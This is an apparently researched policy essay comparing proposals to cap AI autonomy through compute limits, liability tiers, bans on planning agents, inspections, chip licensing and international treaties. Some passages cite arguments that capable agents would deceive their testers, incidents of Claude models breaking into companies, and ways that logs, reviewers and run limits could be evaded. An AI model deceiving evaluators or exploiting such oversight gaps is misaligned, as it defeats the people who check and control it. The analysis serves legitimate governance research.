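Aguirre argues that the worst dangers come from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Developers could still build systems that lack at least one of these properties. A driverless car is autonomous but can only drive, and a superhuman system that answered questions on any subject without acting would lack autonomy.

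Aguirre's essay also proposes limits on computing power, which make it stricter than a cap on autonomy alone. Developers would have to report any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train or that runs at more than 10^18 operations per second. No model's output could depend on more than 10^27 operations in total, and no system could run faster than 10^20 operations per second, roughly the speed of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The total includes preparing the data and training any larger model whose outputs the developer used, so a company couldn't get around the limit by training a small model to copy a huge one. Aguirre hopes these limits would keep AI's general ability at about the human level.

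Liability would come first, because governments can change it faster than they can set up a new regulator. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. Executives could face personal liability for gross negligence and criminal charges in the worst cases, and courts could order dangerous work to stop. Criminal charges would partly address the problem that a company cannot pay more than it owns, because an executive can be imprisoned even if the company has no money. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable, or by keeping its compute to a tenth of the limits or less.

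Regulation would have five tiers. The main requirement would be a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm is below an agreed level.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
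| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Over either compute limit | Banned | Banned |

RT-3 would allow a developer to release the obedient agent if the developer could guarantee that it would stay under control. The proposal therefore works like a temporary cap with a test for lifting it.

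### Three systems in the tiers

Aguirre counts a system as strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do so across a broad range of tasks.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong | RT-1 |
| A driverless taxi | Strong | Weak | Strong if it drives as well as an expert | RT-1 or RT-2 |
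| Claude Code with a leading model | Strong | Strong | Strong in software, debatable elsewhere | RT-2 or RT-3 |

AlphaFold is easy to place. Oddly, the taxi moves into a stricter tier when its driving improves. Claude Code's tier depends on how broad its expertise has to be. A developer that wanted to stay in RT-2 could cite the poor results in Epoch AI's tests as evidence that its product wasn't good enough for RT-3.

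The same model would still count as autonomous under Aguirre's definition if Anthropic sold it without any tools, because a customer could reconnect them within hours. The definition includes systems that people can *easily* make autonomous, and its exemption for passive systems requires them to stay passive "even under modest modification".

Scientist AI, the leading design for a capped AI, might fail the same test. If a conversion that takes a few weeks counts as easy, Scientist AI belongs in RT-3 with the agents. Aguirre acknowledges that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. The essay suggests limiting a system's ability to plan, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either restriction would prevent the system from giving some of the advice that makes a superhuman tool worth having.

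### Banning planners or limiting training

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes to close the route through RT-3 by forbidding developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. The paper argues that such an agent would have an incentive to deceive people, so testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. If this is right, no safety case that relies on tests could justify releasing one. The evidence that recent models often suspect they are being tested gives this argument some support.

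This proposal comes closest to a cap on autonomy, but its terms are hard to define. An agent that plans only an hour ahead might be legal, yet thousands of such agents could leave notes for one another and keep a project going for months. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the law covered a planner that only displays its plans, like Karnofsky's tool.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes limiting ability instead. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Inspectors would have to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 and monitor them to check that developers used only permitted methods. The ban would cover models well below the 2025 frontier, since DeepSeek-R1 took about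 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a secret project of that size would be slow. The coalition would also ban research that advanced AI toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think the coalition could enforce this ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. If a country refused to cooperate, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate from there.

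The proposals would treat agents and predictors very differently.

| | Aguirre | Cohen and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's agents | Need a safety case | Banned if they plan well enough over long periods | Can keep running |
| A new, general, goal-free predictor | Allowed with audits if it is hard to convert and within the compute limits | Probably allowed | Banned if training it takes more than 10^24 operations |

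The international agreement could therefore block Scientist AI while leaving existing agents in use. Its exemptions are for AI with a specific application, such as driving, and a general Predictor has no specific application. Supporters of a cap would need to add an exemption for the Predictor, but inspectors would then have to confirm that a very large training run was producing a predictor and not an agent.

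### Why compute doesn't measure agency

Training compute is a rough guide to how capable a model will be, but a very poor guide to whether the model has goals or what its owner allows it to do. A developer could use 10^26 operations entirely for predicting text, or use half of them for reinforcement learning, and report the same number. A scaffold that turns the finished model into an agent adds nothing to the model's training compute.

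A limit on running speed would allow a great deal of unsupervised work, although it sounds closer to a limit on autonomy. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem produced about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. If each token took a trillion operations, which is only a guess, they averaged about 4 × 10^17 operations per second. That is less than half of Aguirre's threshold for reporting a system and about 240 times below the limit itself. Reading one another's messages would have added to the total, but even a hundredfold increase would have left them under the limit.

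In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on a different measure of ability, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared limits but listed drawbacks to using loss. For a cap on autonomy, the main problem is that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage most likely to give a model goals. A limit on loss would restrict an excellent Predictor as much as the raw model behind an agent.

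Laws have relied on compute because it is easy to count. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing rules that assumed larger pretraining runs lead to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer while answering. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) proposes judging agents by how autonomously they operate rather than by compute.

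### A limit that keeps shrinking

Compute is also becoming a worse guide to ability. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes a clarification that this count includes the later stages of training.

Those models would be well under Aguirre's limit of 10^27 operations. Many might also qualify for the essay's exemption from strict liability, which could apply to models that were trained with up to 10^26 operations and run slowly enough. Aguirre's broader way of counting might raise some of their totals.

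Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. A rule meant to catch dangerous AI would therefore have missed the largest known failure of autonomous agents. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most companies.

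The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, mainly because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues assume it falls by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a factor of about six. The table shows how the compute needed for a model that takes 10^27 operations today would fall if either rate continued.

| Years from now | Operations needed, falling threefold a year | Operations needed, falling sixfold a year |
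|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^19 |

By the end of a ten-year cap, a single H100 could do the work in about six and a half months at the slower rate and in under five hours at the faster one. Neither trend is likely to continue unchanged for that long, but the calculation shows why a fixed limit cannot stay effective for a decade. Lowering the limit every year would help for a while, but it would require inspecting more and more ordinary computers. This is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research. They note that one invention, the transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

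People disagree about whether the Claude figures make compute limits unworkable. In the discussion that backslashN started, one commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than expected, so a pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models may not include the strongest ones, and that whether a limit works depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If those still take 10^26 operations, a limit could work for a few years, but it wouldn't distinguish tools from agents.

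### What could an inspector check?

To find out whether a system is capped, an inspector could look at how its developers trained it, what it has permission to do, how long it runs between reviews, and what its logs contain.

The best way to check a model for goals is to inspect its training. Aguirre describes chips that could produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of compute used to make a model. An inspector could use such a proof to confirm that Scientist AI's training code contained no rewards for results in the world. But the proof would apply only to that version of the model, and an owner could retrain a copy on other chips. A company could also break Bengio's training rule by choosing between versions, and that choice would leave no trace in the code.

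Permissions are easier to check, because an inspector can see whether a system has a bank account, a password to a company's servers or an open internet connection. Banks and cloud companies could help by refusing to accept instructions from software without a person's confirmation. These measures could fail if a customer's own software acts on the AI's answers through an account held in a person's name.

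A limit on how long an agent can run without review would be simple to write. If the law had required a review every hour, it would have affected fewer than one in a thousand turns in Claude Code at the start of 2026. But 10,000 agents that each ran for 59 minutes would together do almost five years of full-time work before a review was required. The limit would have to apply to the whole group and count its actions as well as its hours.

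Logs could reveal such a group. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies record every job their chips run, including its purpose, user, model and number of chip-hours. The records are meant to verify a slowdown in AI research. Dean and Larsen accept that the basic version of their proposal would not withstand determined cheating, but estimate that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent.

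That is accurate enough to show that a company has slowed down, but not to rule out a violation of a ban. If a company had a million chips as fast as an H100 and 6 percent of them were missing from the logs, the missing chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 19 days at full speed. Converting a finished predictor into an agent might need far fewer operations. The logs would also need a new entry, because "serving customers" could mean either answering a question or running a customer's company overnight.

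Approvals are the hardest to inspect, because a careless one looks the same in the records as a careful one. European privacy law addresses a version of this problem by restricting decisions that are based *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily, even though the lender formally grants or refuses the loan. A law on AI agents could likewise include a test of whether the person's approval made any difference.

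Inspectors could test reviewers by slipping harmful requests into their queue and counting how many they block. In a similar test, Anthropic's reviewers blocked only 13.6 percent. A rule requiring reviewers to block 90 percent would disqualify most step-by-step approval as people now practice it and push companies toward fewer, more careful reviews.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) goes further and proposes regulating agency itself. This would catch a system that pursued a goal through the advice it gave, which limits on permissions and run length would miss. But it requires a dependable way to measure a model's goals, which are currently harder to check than its permissions. Inspectors who had such a method could also use it to confirm that an agent was obedient, so better tests would weaken the case for capping autonomy.

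### Open models and secret conversion

None of this works well for models that anyone can download. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, can run on a single H100, so anyone who owns that chip could run the model at home and attach tools to it. The international agreement would let people keep 16 such chips without monitoring. Aguirre would give open models no exemption from safety rules and would have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. The chapter *Engineering the future* in the online edition of Keep The Future Human calls for strong restrictions on what developers may release. Those restrictions would apply to future models, but governments cannot recall the copies people already have.

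Companies that keep their models private are easier to inspect, but an inspector may have little time. Suppose an owner secretly converts a capped system into an autonomous one at a random moment, and each later inspection has a 50% chance of detecting the change.

| How often inspectors visit | Average time until they notice |
|---|---|
| Every three months | About four and a half months |
| Every month | About six weeks |
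| Every week | 10 or 11 days |
| Every day | A day and a half |

The quarterly reports in the first phase of Aguirre's plan would be far too slow. Even daily visits might be too slow, since the runs in which Claude models broke into real companies took between 10 and 34 hours. Inspections can deter owners who expect to be caught, but they can't reliably stop the first harmful act.

Aguirre's chips could respond faster, because a regulator would license a small amount of computation at a time and a chip would stop when its license ran out. The regulator could shut down a converted system within minutes if it knew about the conversion. The chips would report how much they computed but not whether a person had approved the result, so someone would still have to detect the conversion from logs or permissions. A government that controlled the licenses could also turn off a company's AI for political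 reasons. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some authoritarian risk, but they expect uncontrolled development to concentrate power more.

How long a violator needs also depends on what equipment already exists. If countries destroyed their AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to let people keep their chips and existing models, which preserves most of today's benefits but leaves much less time to respond.

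### Refrigerants and germ weapons

Governments have sometimes given up a useful technology. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined, and they have eliminated about 99 percent of the substances the treaty controls. It helped that only a few companies made most CFCs, acceptable substitutes were available, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

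People still cheated on the treaty. Emissions of one banned gas began rising after 2012, and scientists reported the rise in 2018. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The treaty survived this years-long violation because the ozone layer changes slowly and anyone with the right instruments could measure the gas in the air.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned an entire class of weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its weapons program until it employed tens of thousands of people. Laboratories that made vaccines could also prepare weapons, which made the work easy to disguise. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

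AI shares some of the features that made CFCs easier to regulate. Aguirre points out that one company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes most of the chips. Controls on chips could therefore resemble the Montreal Protocol. A capped system could also be an acceptable substitute for an agent, as other chemicals were for CFCs, if it provided most of what customers want. But an agent on a private server is as hard to detect as a weapons program inside a vaccine laboratory, so a ban on autonomy alone would be more like the Biological Weapons Convention.

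Military rivals may also reject a substitute. Aguirre notes that armies have chosen not to create genetically engineered soldiers, but concedes that outsiders have a poor record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they strongly want.

### What governments have agreed to

Most government limits on advanced AI are still about ability. California's 2025 law SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general models trained with more than 10^25. The AI Act also directly limits autonomy in one narrow case. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or another physical trait, at least two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

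The most ambitious American proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 23, 2026. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules were in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

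Whether such a law would allow a superhuman tool depends on how it defines superintelligence. A definition based on ability would ban Scientist AI if the design succeeded, while one based on autonomy might ban products that millions of people already use. Del Schlangen raises the second problem in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), arguing that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

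In September, the United States and China created a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The channel could help after an accident such as the Hugging Face attack, but it doesn't limit what either country may build.

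They came closest to a cap in November, when Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that people should stay in the loop on major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how this would work. The promise directly concerns autonomy, but it is unusually hard to verify. A single software setting may determine whether a drone waits for its operator's approval, and neither army is likely to let the other inspect its code.
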